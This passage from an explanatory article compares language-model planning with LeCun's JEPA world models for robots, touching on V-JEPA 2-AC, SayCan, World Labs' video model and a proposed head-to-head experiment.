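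Dubois also describes a path from language models to JEPA, with three intermediate steps. A model can first predict several tokens at once instead of one, then a summary of the text to come, then its own next internal state. Models can learn all three from ordinary text. The last step, predicting the results of physical actions, requires recordings of actions and their consequences. He estimates that about a billion such samples exist, compared with about ten trillion tokens of text. This gap may matter less than he fears, because V-JEPA 2-AC did most of its learning from video without recorded actions, and its 62 hours of robot data, at four frames per second, amount to only about 900,000 samples.

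*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives Dubois some mathematical support. It shows that predicting the next token has the form of a JEPA that matches the beginning of a document with its continuation. But the two parts also share the author's style and word choice. The paper argues, partly heuristically, that a language model therefore spends some of its capacity on style, and that matching different descriptions of the same scene would be a better way to learn about the scene. The paper thus supports both a continuous path between the two approaches and LeCun's view that ordinary text is a poor source for learning about the physical world.

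Dubois concedes that current language models cannot plan with a world model that predicts the results of actions. He differs from LeCun mainly in expecting gradual steps towards this kind of planning instead of a fresh start.

Some developers still pursue the pixel prediction that LeCun argues against. In September, World Labs, a company led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, released a model that generates up to a minute of video while keeping the three-dimensional scene consistent. The company says in *Atlas* (2026) that performance improves with more computation and that it expects this to continue. The announcement is weak evidence about whether such a model could choose a robot's movements faster or more reliably than Cosmos did, because generating a convincing video doesn't show that a model can plan successfully.

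The two approaches may suit different levels of the same task. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) contrasts the forces in a robot's joints, which change every few milliseconds, with actions such as "insert the battery", which take seconds or minutes. LeCun wants several levels of prediction, with the higher ones leaving out more detail to predict further ahead. A sentence such as "find a sponge" leaves out nearly everything about how the arm should move. SayCan searched at that level, where text worked fairly well, while V-JEPA 2-AC searched among movements of a few centimetres, which would be impractical to describe individually in words.

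No experiment has yet directly compared a planner that searches among written descriptions of a scene with one that searches among representations of it. A fair test would give both planners the same robot arm, goals and planning time. It should also count how many objects each planner breaks, because a success rate does not distinguish a failure that breaks a cup from one that leaves it intact.
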